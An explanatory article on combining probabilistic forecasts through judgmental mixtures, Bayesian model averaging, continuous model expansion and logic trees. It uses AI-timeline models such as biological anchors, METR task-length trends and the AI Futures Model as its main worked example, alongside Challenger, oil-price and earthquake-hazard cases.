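# Combining forecasts from several quantitative models by mixture, Bayesian model averaging and stacking

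## Models, predictive distributions and weighted mixtures

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same unknown quantity into one. Meteorologists use it with weather models, and economists with models of inflation and growth. Here the forecasts are probability distributions rather than single numbers, and the main example is the year in which artificial intelligence reaches some milestone, such as outperforming people at every task. Researchers have built several quantitative models of such dates, which disagree by decades. A government office deciding how much to spend on preparation, and how soon, needs a single distribution for its cost calculation. Three ways to produce one are a mixture with weights set by judgment, Bayesian model averaging, and stacking. All three take a weighted average of the models' probabilities, but they differ in how they set the weights.

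### Kinds of AI timeline model

Compute-based models estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI of the required ability, usually by analogy with the human brain, and then project when a developer could afford that much. The best known is in the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, which gave a median of about 2050. Progress since then has been faster than the report assumed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites updated runs of compute-based models that centre on about 2030.

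Other models extend a trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish with a 50% success rate, based on the time a human professional would need. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A forecaster chooses the length that would amount to full automation and finds the date when the trend reaches it. Revenue trends can be extended in the same way. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, starts from revenue of roughly 20 billion dollars a year at the leading AI companies, growing about 4.1-fold annually, and reaches 100 trillion dollars around the end of 2031. The group's August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), uses task length, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers as three alternative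 ways to make the same forecast.

Base-rate models leave out nearly all detail about the technology. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts and estimates the chance that one of the coming attempts succeeds. It builds on Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to success on the next attempt after n failures. The rule implies an even chance on the first attempt, which Davidson thought far too high for AI and replaced. A 2023 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, summarised the model's result as an 11% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 20% by 2100. For biological anchors, the same review gave 47% and 78% by the same dates.

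Surveys and forecasting sites collect judgments rather than run a model, but planners see their forecasts alongside those from models, and including them widens the range. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2026, and central estimates in the 2030s from compute-based models. The range widened later in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an expert median of 2050, conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving before 2100. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported model forecasts that put the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

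Part of this gap comes from definitions. An AI that can replace AI researchers is a different milestone from one that outperforms professionals in every desk job, and the 2023 survey itself produced a median of 2116 when the question was about the full automation of labour. Averaging forecasts of different milestones doesn't give the probability of any one event, so the components of a mixture have to forecast the same event, or the analyst has to translate them first. Sarma and colleagues find that even people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially, and combining forecasts is a way to handle this remaining disagreement.

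They also advise decision-makers to test plans against several coherent accounts of how AI progress unfolds, rather than treat each forecast as one more data point to average. This is a good way to spot a plan that fails badly under one account, but it doesn't determine how much money to put behind each plan. An office that spends as if arrival before 2030 were unlikely has given a low weight to the models that predict it, even if no one wrote that weight down.

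### Reading a predictive distribution

A model of an arrival date has parameters, such as the speed at which a trend doubles, and the modeller does not know their exact values. The model's predictive distribution averages over that uncertainty:

$$p(\tilde{y}\mid y, M_k)=\int p(\tilde{y}\mid\theta_k, y, M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid y, M_k)\,d\theta_k$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the unknown (the arrival year), $y$ the data so far, $M_k$ the model and $\theta_k$ its parameters. Suppose a trend model gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2030 if the trend doubles every four months and a 10% chance if it doubles every eight, and suppose the data leave the two speeds equally likely. The predictive probability is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. When a model has many parameters, modellers usually estimate the predictive probability by simulation. They draw a set of parameter values, run the model, note the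 arrival year, and repeat. The share of runs in which the event has happened by a given year estimates the probability of arrival by that year.

A hypothetical model, A, spreads its probability evenly over the ten years from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037. Its *density*, the probability per unit of time at a given moment, is 0.1 per year throughout that decade and zero outside it. Its *cumulative probability* F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, so F(2030) = 0.3. A *quantile* is the date at which F(t) reaches a given probability. Model A's 90% quantile is 2036, and its median, or 50% quantile, is 2032.

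The *log score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability or density it gave to what happened, and higher is better. Model A scores ln 0.1, or −2.30, if the event comes in 2034, and minus infinity if it comes in 2050, because it gave that year a density of zero. The log score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a score of −0.61 from saying 70% and −0.76 from exaggerating to 90%.

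Cumulative probabilities of arrival need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen, or may happen only after the period the model covers. This is often not clear from published medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Treating these figures, which are medians across the group, as one forecaster's view gives unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065. Putting the 2050 figure into a mixture with a model that allows for "never" would therefore combine a conditional forecast with an unconditional one.

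Weather forecasters have the same difficulty. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, predict the date of the first hard freeze in Norway and neighbouring areas from two sets of simulated autumns, one ending in mid-November and the other at the end of December. If the temperature has not fallen below zero when a simulation ends, they record only that the freeze comes after the last simulated day, which statisticians call a censored observation. They work with the survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t), the probability that the event has not yet happened by time t.

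### The mixture

Steel (2019) argues in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* that choosing the best of several rival models and discarding the others throws away the evidence in the discarded models and understates the uncertainty. He cites a study that ran 20 defensible models of the deterrent effect of capital punishment. Their estimates of the net number of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9. Reporting just one of those models would have conveyed more confidence than the full set of results supports.

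A mixture keeps all the models. With K component models, cumulative probabilities $F_1,\dots,F_K$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$,

$$F(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(t),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1.$$

The same weights apply to the densities. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call the resulting mixture the linear pool, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone, and describe it as the prevalent way to combine predictive distributions. They also point out that, in theory, it would be better to pool the information behind the forecasts and derive a new forecast from all of it. But forecasters seldom can or will share everything they know, so the analyst has to work with their distributions instead.

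Now add an invented model B, which spreads its probability evenly over the sixty years from the start of 2030 to the start of 2090, with a median of 2060. Equal weights give these cumulative probabilities:

| By the start of | Model A | Model B | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| 2036 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2046 | 100% | 27% | 63% |
| 2060 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

In every row the mixture's probability is the average of the two models' probabilities, but its median is not the average of their medians. The two medians are 2032 and 2060, which average to 2046, yet the mixture reaches 50% ten years earlier, in 2036, because by then model A gives a 90% probability of arrival and model B gives 10%. The mixture's mean is the average of the two models' means, and it is also 2046. A planner who averaged the published medians would take 2046 as the even-odds date, although the mixture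 gives a 63% chance of arrival by then.

To simulate a year from the mixture, one picks a model at random, using the weights as probabilities, and draws a year from that model. Drawing a year from each model and averaging the two would instead centre the results on 2046, even though model A gives probability 1 to the event happening before then. The mixture preserves the disagreement between the models, and its variance includes both the distance between their means and the uncertainty within each model.

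Epoch AI's 2023 review includes distributions, now dated, for biological anchors and semi-informative priors. An equally weighted mixture of the two gives 7% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 49% by 2100, so its median falls just after 2100, even though biological anchors alone had a median of 2052. The two medians can't be averaged, because the review lists the one for semi-informative priors only as later than 2100.

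A mixture gives up a little accuracy if one model turns out to be right, but protects a planner against relying on one that turns out to be badly wrong. If the event comes in 2034, model A has a log score of −2.30, model B −4.09 and the equal mixture −2.84. If it comes in 2050, model A scores minus infinity, model B again −4.09 and the mixture −4.79. The mixture's density is never lower than $w_k$ times the density of component k, so its score can fall short of that component's by at most $-\ln w_k$, which is 0.69 for a weight of one half. This limit grows as the weight shrinks, so a model with a tiny weight offers little protection.

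The weights in a mixture can come from three sources. In a judgmental mixture, a person or team states how much they trust each model. In Bayesian model averaging, each weight is the posterior probability that the model generated the observed data. The analyst starts with a prior belief in each model and updates it by how well the model predicted those data. In stacking, the analyst chooses the weights that give the whole mixture the best predictive score on data not used to fit the models.

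### M-closed and M-open problems

The appropriate source of weights depends on how the candidate models relate to the truth. Statisticians call a situation *M-closed* when the process that generates the data is among the candidates. Suppose a friend is driving to your house by either the motorway or the back roads, and you know from experience how long each route takes and how much that varies. You then have two models of her arrival time, one of which is correct, and a 70% weight on the motorway model means there is a 70% probability that she took the motorway.

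Suppose instead that you compare two navigation apps, each of which estimates the journey time from its own simplified model of traffic. The true process involves every driver on the road, and nobody could write it down. This case is called *M-open*. Each app has zero probability of being exactly right, but it still makes sense to ask how much to rely on each. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) also lists an intermediate case, *M-complete*, in which the forecaster could state the true model but works with simpler ones for convenience.

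Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, and statisticians disagree about how much this matters when the problem is M-open. Yao and colleagues call the method flawed in that setting. Steel accepts that M-open is the more realistic description of economics but still uses the method, because he interprets a model's prior probability as a belief that the model would be a useful proxy for the real process.

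AI timeline models are clearly M-open. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. A later surprise gives a more concrete reason to treat these models as M-open. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated from figures published by METR that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability under 4% to a speed-up that large by that date. They took this seriously enough to look for what the model had got wrong, but reached no firm conclusion, and a single surprise of this size would not refute a model.

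## Uncertainty inside one model and disagreement between models

When an outcome occurs that a model gave a probability of less than 4%, as happened with the AI speed-up in November 2026, either the model was sound and the outcome was rare, or the model's structure was wrong and its estimate was poor. Rerunning the model can't settle which, because every run assumes the same structure.

### Monte Carlo propagation

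*Monte Carlo propagation* is the usual name for the simulation described in the previous section, which turns uncertainty about a model's parameters into uncertainty about its output. Suppose AI agents can now finish tasks that take a person one hour, this length doubles at a steady pace, and AI will automate coding once the length reaches some much higher value. The wait is then the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. The modeller knows neither the doubling time nor the required length exactly, and proceeds as follows:

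1. Give each parameter a probability distribution. The doubling time might have an 80% chance of lying between three and nine months, and the required length an 80% chance of lying between one month and ten years of work.
2. Draw one value of each at random, say a doubling time of four months and a required length of 1,024 hours.
3. Run the model. Going from one hour to 1,024 takes ten doublings, so the event comes in 40 months.
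4. Repeat many times. Another draw might be seven months and 16,384 hours, which is 14 doublings and a wait of 98 months.
5. Sort the arrival dates and count the share that fall before each date of interest.

If two parameters tend to be high together, the draws have to reflect that, or the spread of dates will be wrong. The number of runs matters less. With 10,000 runs, an estimated probability of 30% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and a million runs would cut this to a twentieth of a point. More runs reduce only this sampling error. Every run multiplied a doubling time by a number of doublings, so the simulated spread leaves out the possibility that doublings speed up, slow down or stop.

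More data don't always resolve disagreement between models, because models with different structures can fit everything observed so far and still give different forecasts for new conditions. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, gives an example from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers worried that rubber seals in the booster rockets would erode at the forecast temperature of 31 °F, but no shuttle had flown below 53 °F. Draper fitted six models of erosion to the 23 earlier flights. Five of them were almost indistinguishable over the temperatures already flown, yet their average estimates of the chance of erosion at 31 °F ranged from 54% to 97%. An earlier analysis using one of these models had estimated that chance at between 50% and 100%, with 90% confidence. Averaging over all six, weighted by their posterior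 probabilities, widened the interval to between 33% and 100%.

In the discussion printed with the paper, Michael Lavine pointed out that even this wider interval could mislead. If the shuttle had flown many more times in warm weather, the calculated uncertainty at 31 °F would have shrunk towards zero, even though nobody would have learned anything about cold-weather launches. Forecasts of AI milestones have the same problem, because the data come from systems weaker than the one being forecast.

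### The variance of a mixture

The two parts of a mixture's variance, the uncertainty within each model and the disagreement between models, are easy to calculate. Let model k have weight $w_k$ and give the arrival date Y a mean of $\mu_k$ and a variance of $\sigma_k^2$. The mixture's mean is $\mu=\sum_k w_k\mu_k$. Under model k, the average of $Y^2$ is $\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2$, so under the mixture it is the weighted average of those values. Subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the variance:

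$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\sum_k w_k(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2)-\mu^2=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{within models}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2}_{\text{between models}}$$

The last step works because the weighted average of $(\mu_k-\mu)^2$ is the weighted average of $\mu_k^2$ minus $\mu^2$.

Suppose two models have equal weights, one with a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of two years, and the other with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of three years. The within-model variance is (4 + 9)/2, or 6.5. Each mean lies 7.5 years from the mixture's mean of mid-2037, so the between-model variance is 7.5², or 56.25. The total variance is 62.75, about 90% of which comes from disagreement between the models. The mixture's standard deviation is therefore 7.9 years, whereas someone who ran only one of the models would report two or three.

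Even the correct standard deviation is a poor summary here. If both models have bell-shaped distributions, less than 3% of the probability falls between 2035 and 2040, and nearly all the rest lies in two separate humps on either side. A reader who saw "mid-2037, give or take eight years" would probably picture a single hump centred on 2037.

The variance reduction described in much of the literature on combining forecasts doesn't contradict this, because it comes from averaging the predictions themselves. *Model averaging in ecology* (Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues) shows that the equal-weight average of two uncorrelated predictions with the same variance has half that variance. Its error also falls if neither prediction is biased. In the example above, the average of the two dates would have a standard deviation of only 1.8 years around mid-2037, a date that is unlikely under both models.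 Draper notes that a combined forecast can be less uncertain than its inputs only if all the inputs are assumed to be unbiased. Two models whose means are 15 years apart can't both be unbiased.

The decomposition needs a finite mean and variance, which a timeline model doesn't have if it allows for "never". The same argument still works for the yes-or-no question of whether the event has happened by a certain date. If model k gives probability $p_k$ and the mixture gives p, then

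$$p(1-p)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)+\sum_k w_k(p_k-p)^2.$$

Models A and B of the previous section gave probabilities of 90% and 10% that the event happens by the start of 2036. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from uncertainty within the models and 0.16 from disagreement between them. Nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty about whether the event happens by that date therefore comes from not knowing which model to believe.

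### Forecasts of the 1986 oil price

Including the disagreement between models in a forecast's spread doesn't guarantee that the spread is wide enough. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast the price of oil up to 2020. They ran ten leading econometric models under each of twelve scenarios, with different assumptions about supply, demand and growth. Their summary report concentrated on the "reference" scenario as a plausible middle case.

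Draper calculates that, with equal weights on the ten models, that scenario gave an average forecast of about 39 dollars a barrel for 1986, with 90% limits of about 27 and 51 dollars. The actual price was about 13 dollars. He cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested 500 billion dollars in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

The range from 27 to 51 dollars came entirely from disagreement between models. It left out uncertainty about the scenario and uncertainty within each model, which the group had not tried to assess. To include both, Draper gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and each of the others a probability between 0.04 and 0.08. He also assumed that the actual price would vary around each model's forecast with a standard deviation of 25% of that forecast. The resulting distribution had a mean of 46 dollars and a variance of 895. About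 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models under the same scenario, and 20% from uncertainty within the models.

The actual price of 13 dollars was still below this distribution's 1% quantile of 14 dollars. Draper regards the result as a partial success, because 13 dollars was now unlikely rather than out of the question, and decision-makers who saw such a distribution would have hedged more. This is fair, but he chose the 25% figure and the scenario probabilities after the event. He says that the necessary information existed in 1980 and that other scenario probabilities led to similar conclusions.

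His table of scenarios also shows that the extra width came mostly from two in which the OPEC countries suddenly cut production. Their average forecasts were 82 and 121 dollars, and they account for more than three-quarters of the variance between scenarios. Adding the neglected scenarios therefore stretched the distribution mostly upwards and moved its mean further from the actual price. Even the most optimistic scenario had an average forecast of 29 dollars. The working group had concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how rapidly prices would rise, and when all the models in a mixture share an assumption, the mixture doesn't include the uncertainty about that assumption.

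### Building one larger model

A mixture treats its components as separate alternatives. Sometimes a modeller can instead write one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases, with a parameter that moves smoothly from one to another. Draper calls this *continuous model expansion*. If α is the new parameter, the predictive distribution is

$$p(\tilde{y}\mid y)=\int p(\tilde{y}\mid\alpha,y)\,p(\alpha\mid y)\,d\alpha,$$

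where the integral plays the part that the weighted sum plays in a mixture. His early example is a 1962 reanalysis of Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights. The statistician Ronald Fisher had assumed that the errors followed a normal distribution. George Box and George Tiao replaced it with a family of symmetric distributions in which one parameter sets the shape, so that the normal was one member among many.

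The growth of task length can be treated in the same way. Let T be the time that the next doubling takes, and let each later doubling take g times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

$$t_n=T\,\frac{1-g^n}{1-g}\quad(g\neq 1),\qquad t_n=nT\quad(g=1).$$

Growth is exponential when g is 1, *superexponential* (faster than exponential) when g is below 1, and subexponential when g is above 1. Suppose the current task length is 15 minutes, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and the target is ten years of human work at 2,000 hours a year, which is about 16.3 doublings away:

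| Growth factor g | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 37 months |
| 0.95 | 51 months |
| 1.00 | 73 months |
| 1.05 | 109 months |

A mixture of the first and third rows is an extreme prior for g, with all the probability on two points. It gives no weight to a factor of 0.95, although anyone who considers both 0.90 and 1.00 plausible has little reason to exclude it. A smooth prior covers the values in between and some beyond.

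In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends fitting a larger model rather than averaging smaller ones, even when the smaller models seem incompatible, though he admits that he doesn't always do this. He makes an exception when the analyst has to use priors that carry almost no information about the parameters, because averaging several small models can then do better than fitting the large one. With an informative prior, the large model can pull doubtful parameters towards zero by itself, which weakens the case for averaging small models.

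Dormann and colleagues compared four ways of calculating uncertainty for a set of simple, nested linear regressions. Only the full regression, which contains all the others, gave intervals that covered the truth as often as they should. Intervals from a mixture were too narrow. But the researchers say the argument for using the full model doesn't extend in any obvious way to models that don't nest, or to models of a process, where they see no alternative to averaging.

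The choice therefore depends mostly on how the rival models are related. If they differ by degree, as the rows of the table do, the larger model is better, because the intermediate cases are real possibilities and the analyst can update the growth factor as data arrive. A mixture is better when there are no meaningful intermediate cases, as with Draper's twelve oil scenarios, or with two forecasts based on different quantities, such as the computation in a human brain and the length of tasks that AI can finish. An analyst can also do both, expanding each model as far as makes sense and then mixing the results.

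Draper warns that a parameter of interest must keep the same meaning throughout an expanded model, which is often hard to arrange. An arrival date avoids this problem because it is a future observable, which has the same meaning in every model.

### Growth shapes in AI 2027

AI forecasters have tried both approaches on the same trend. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) supported the scenario with an estimate of when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's task-length trend, starting from a task length of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

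The two forecasters gave very different central estimates of the required task length, ten years for Eli Lifland and six weeks for Nikola Jurkovic. For the shape of the trend, each used a mixture with roughly 40% on exponential growth, roughly 40% on superexponential growth in which every doubling took 10% less time than the last, and most of the remainder on subexponential growth. The first two cases are the rows for 1.00 and 0.90 in the table. The simulation then shortened the wait in both, on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

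A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism in June 2025, much of it about the superexponential component. With a growth factor g of 0.90 and a first doubling that takes T months, all future doublings together take at most T/(1 − g), or 45 months, after which the task length is infinite, so the starting point hardly matters. If AI could currently manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, Lifland's target would be about 52 doublings away rather than 16. The extra doublings would add 13 years under exponential growth but eight months under superexponential growth. titotal reports that a reader who put 15 nanoseconds into the published code still got a single most likely arrival date in mid-2026.

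The original simulation also drew the doubling time and the required task length from distributions but fixed the 10% reduction as a constant, although that number did most to determine the result. The data could not determine that number. When titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points, the fits were almost equally good, but by 2030 one curve had reached an infinite task length and the other a length of a few months.

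Another objection concerned the speed-up from AI research. When run backwards, the code implied that AI progress had sped up between 2022 and 2025 by far more than the 3–30% that Jurkovic attributed to AI assistance. Including the speed-up also made the component labelled "exponential" superexponential.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. On the nanosecond test, they replied that they would have given rapid acceleration a much lower probability if current task lengths had been that short, and they accepted that the simulation handled this crudely. This is a reasonable defence of the probabilities, but it means that the 40% was a judgment about 2025, not a general property of the trend. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, their longer answer, rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the errors make the model bad. In their first reply, they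 had also said that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median, but a note added later called a significant move plausible.

Lifland had changed the model in May, before the criticism appeared. He gave the 10% reduction its own distribution and let the acceleration begin at a randomly chosen task length rather than immediately. AI 2027 describes the effect of these changes as noticeable but not large. titotal saw no good reason for the delayed start.

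All the growth shapes also shared some conditions. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, another edition of the same forecast, lists these as no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. As with the oil price, mixing the components could not put any probability on these conditions failing.

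### A continuous parameter and a simpler model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the separate shapes with a continuous growth factor, similar to g, that sets how much harder or easier each doubling becomes with growth in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms). A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and users of the model's website can choose values above or below 1.

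The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, and the growth factor was not the main reason. At their central settings, the old model's superexponential and exponential versions predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and September 2028. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, and says that improvements like this moved its views more than new evidence did. The 2025 mixture covered a 20-month disagreement between its components but not a larger source of error that affected all of them.

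METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, found that the growth factor alone could move the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. An AC is an AI that a leading AI company would be less willing to lose than its human software engineers. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reported that switching to exponential growth delayed the AC in his own version by five years, to 2034. When he combined exponential growth with the faster doubling of recent years, he got 2030.

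A range of 21 years from one parameter is a large price for a smooth transition between shapes. Continuous expansion removes the need to choose weights for separate models, but the analyst has to choose a prior for the new parameter, and where the data say little, the result depends on that prior instead. Kwa's own conclusion was that task length is too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. He built a model without it, which has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33:

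$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v\,(\ln CS-\ln E)}}$$

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of human research labour, C is the amount of computation, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much human labour if AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as much if AI does 99%. That labour and the growing supply of computation raise S at a rate that depends on α, ζ and β. A higher S raises effective compute, CS, which in turn raises f. AI can do half the tasks when effective compute equals E, and the parameter v sets how quickly automation then spreads.

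METR ran a Monte Carlo simulation of this model, drawing the parameters independently from ranges that Kwa describes as educated guesses. One of these ranges assumes that AI was doing between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa deliberately made several assumptions that delay this date, such as ruling out superexponential growth in task length and never letting automation reach 100%. The result depends most on β, which measures how much harder further software improvements become, and on v.

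The two models give similar results, which Kwa takes as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are robust to simplification. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he based his model on the larger one and took many of his parameter values from existing timeline models. He also writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. A planner would need to treat those exceptions as additional model structures and assign them their own probabilities.

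The AI Futures Project made a similar point in its reply. It welcomed the attempt to use *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work, but said the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output.

Kwa and the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether measurements of uplift would narrow the range. Kwa argued that such measurements could already count against the slowest settings of the growth factor. He calculated that if AI did 37.5% of the research work at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier, and automation continued along the same S-shaped curve, the AC would arrive before about 2045, so 2049 looks too late. The AI Futures Project answered that there was still very little evidence about current uplift or about whether its growth follows such a curve. Both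 sides thought uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026. In its August 2026 revision, the project used uplift alongside task length and revenue and set their weights by judgment.

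## Setting mixture weights by judgment

Lifland and Jurkovic put roughly 40% on exponential growth in their 2025 forecast, a weight they set by judgment rather than calculating it from data. Such a weight may be the probability that a model's assumptions hold, the probability that the model is the best of those available, or a rating of the forecaster's trust in it. The calculation is the same in each case, but the result follows from the rules of probability only if the weights are probabilities that the models' assumptions hold.

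### What a weight can mean

Let $H_k$ be the hypothesis that the assumptions of model k hold, and let E be the event that AI reaches a milestone by some date. If exactly one of the hypotheses is true, E can happen together with $H_1$, or together with $H_2$, and so on, and these cases don't overlap. Their probabilities therefore add up:

$$P(E)=\sum_{k} P(E\text{ and }H_k)=\sum_{k} P(H_k)\,P(E\mid H_k).$$

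This is the *law of total probability*. The forecaster supplies the weight $P(H_k)$, and the model supplies $P(E\mid H_k)$. The hypotheses must be *mutually exclusive* (no two can be true together) and *collectively exhaustive* (at least one must be true). Suppose two hypotheses are independent, each is 60% likely, and either would make the event certain. The sum gives 120%. Rescaling the weights to 50% each gives 100%, which is still wrong. The chance that at least one hypothesis holds is 84%, so the event's probability is 84% plus the probability that neither holds and the event still happens.

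The sum can also fail when the weights are probabilities of being the best model. Suppose three models give 10%, 20% and 30% for arrival by 2035, and a forecaster is sure that the third is the best. The mixture then gives 30%, but the forecaster may think that all three models predict arrival too late and that the true probability is 50%. The law of total probability does apply here, because exactly one model is the best, ignoring ties. The mistake is to treat a model's output as the probability of arrival given that the model is the best, since even the best model may be poor.

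Ratings of trust have no fixed scale. Someone who rates two models 8 and 4 out of 10 gets weights of two-thirds and one-third after rescaling. Someone who rates them 2 and 1 gets the same weights, despite having little confidence in either model. A mixture with such weights may still forecast well, but its output doesn't follow from the forecaster's beliefs, so using it needs another justification, such as a record of past forecasts.

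### Logic trees in earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers have the most developed practice of weighting models by judgment. They estimate the chance that shaking at a site, such as a nuclear power plant, will exceed a given strength within a given period. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023) point out in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* that earthquake records often cover only a few centuries, whereas fully testing a hazard model would require thousands of years of data.

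The standard tool since the 1980s has been the *logic tree*. Each uncertain part of the analysis is a node, with a branch for every alternative model or parameter value. The weights of the branches at a node sum to one. A path through the tree makes one complete hazard model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a hazard-calculation program, has an example with three possible angles for a fault and two models of ground shaking, which make six paths. If one of the angles has a weight of 0.5 and one of the shaking models 0.6, the path through both has a weight of 0.3. The weighted average of the results from all six paths is the *mean hazard*, which is a mixture in the sense used here. When a tree has too many paths to run them all, the program can sample paths at random.

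The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) gives detailed instructions for setting the weights. The process is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which designed it after two 1980s studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results. In the version now most common, supporters of rival models defend them at a workshop. A separate team, whose members must be impartial, then builds the logic tree and chooses the weights, and a review panel questions the reasons for each weight. In the most elaborate version, each expert builds a separate tree, and a facilitator merges the trees, generally with equal weights. One such study, of Swiss nuclear sites, produced 10²⁶ combinations of branches.

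Several of the rules would suit AI forecasting too. The NRC wants early results rescaled so that experts can see which choices matter without seeing the hazard itself, because people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it. A forecaster who watches the combined arrival date while adjusting the weights could easily steer it towards a date they already had in mind. The guidelines also forbid trying to appear inclusive by giving a small weight to a model that the team considers indefensible. They warn that published models may not span the full range of possibilities, so a team usually has to build new ones.

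Even so, the guidelines acknowledge that no quantitative test can prove that a tree represents the range of defensible views. According to Zanetti and colleagues, the experts don't have to agree on a model, only that the combined distribution represents them as a group or represents the wider scientific community. The result may therefore be one that no expert believes, and a weight in such a tree partly measures a model's support in the field.

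The choice of weights can have large practical effects. Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Logic tree branches’ weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, analysed a site in Tehran using several ways of selecting and weighting models of ground shaking, and found that the calculated acceleration varied by up to 50% for common types of building.

### Are branch weights probabilities?

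Seismologists have argued since 2005 about what the weights mean. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubted that the branches of a real logic tree can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. These requirements also conflict, because adding models makes the tree less likely to omit a possibility but more likely to include two versions of the same model, which is then counted twice.

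In 2011 Scherbaum and Kuehn defined a weight as a degree of belief that a model "is the one that should be used", which avoids having to call any model true. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, gave a similar answer to critics who said that the weights break the axioms of probability. He argued that models are never true but some are better than others, so a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those considered, and exactly one branch must be the best. This is a good defence of treating the weights as probabilities, but it doesn't justify the weighted sum because, as explained above, the hazard estimate from the best model in the tree may still be wrong.

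Analysts use weights without having settled whether they are probabilities. The NRC describes a weight as the team's relative confidence in a branch, and says the weights must sum to one because analysts later treat them as probabilities. OpenQuake users can regard a weight as either a degree of confidence or a probability.

Zanetti and colleagues distinguish strong from weak exhaustiveness. Strong exhaustiveness requires a tree to include every possible value, which is realistic for a parameter such as the largest magnitude a fault can produce. Weak exhaustiveness requires only the alternatives recognised in the scientific literature, which is usually the best anyone can do for whole models. A tree that is only weakly exhaustive gives the hazard on the condition that one of the published models is right.

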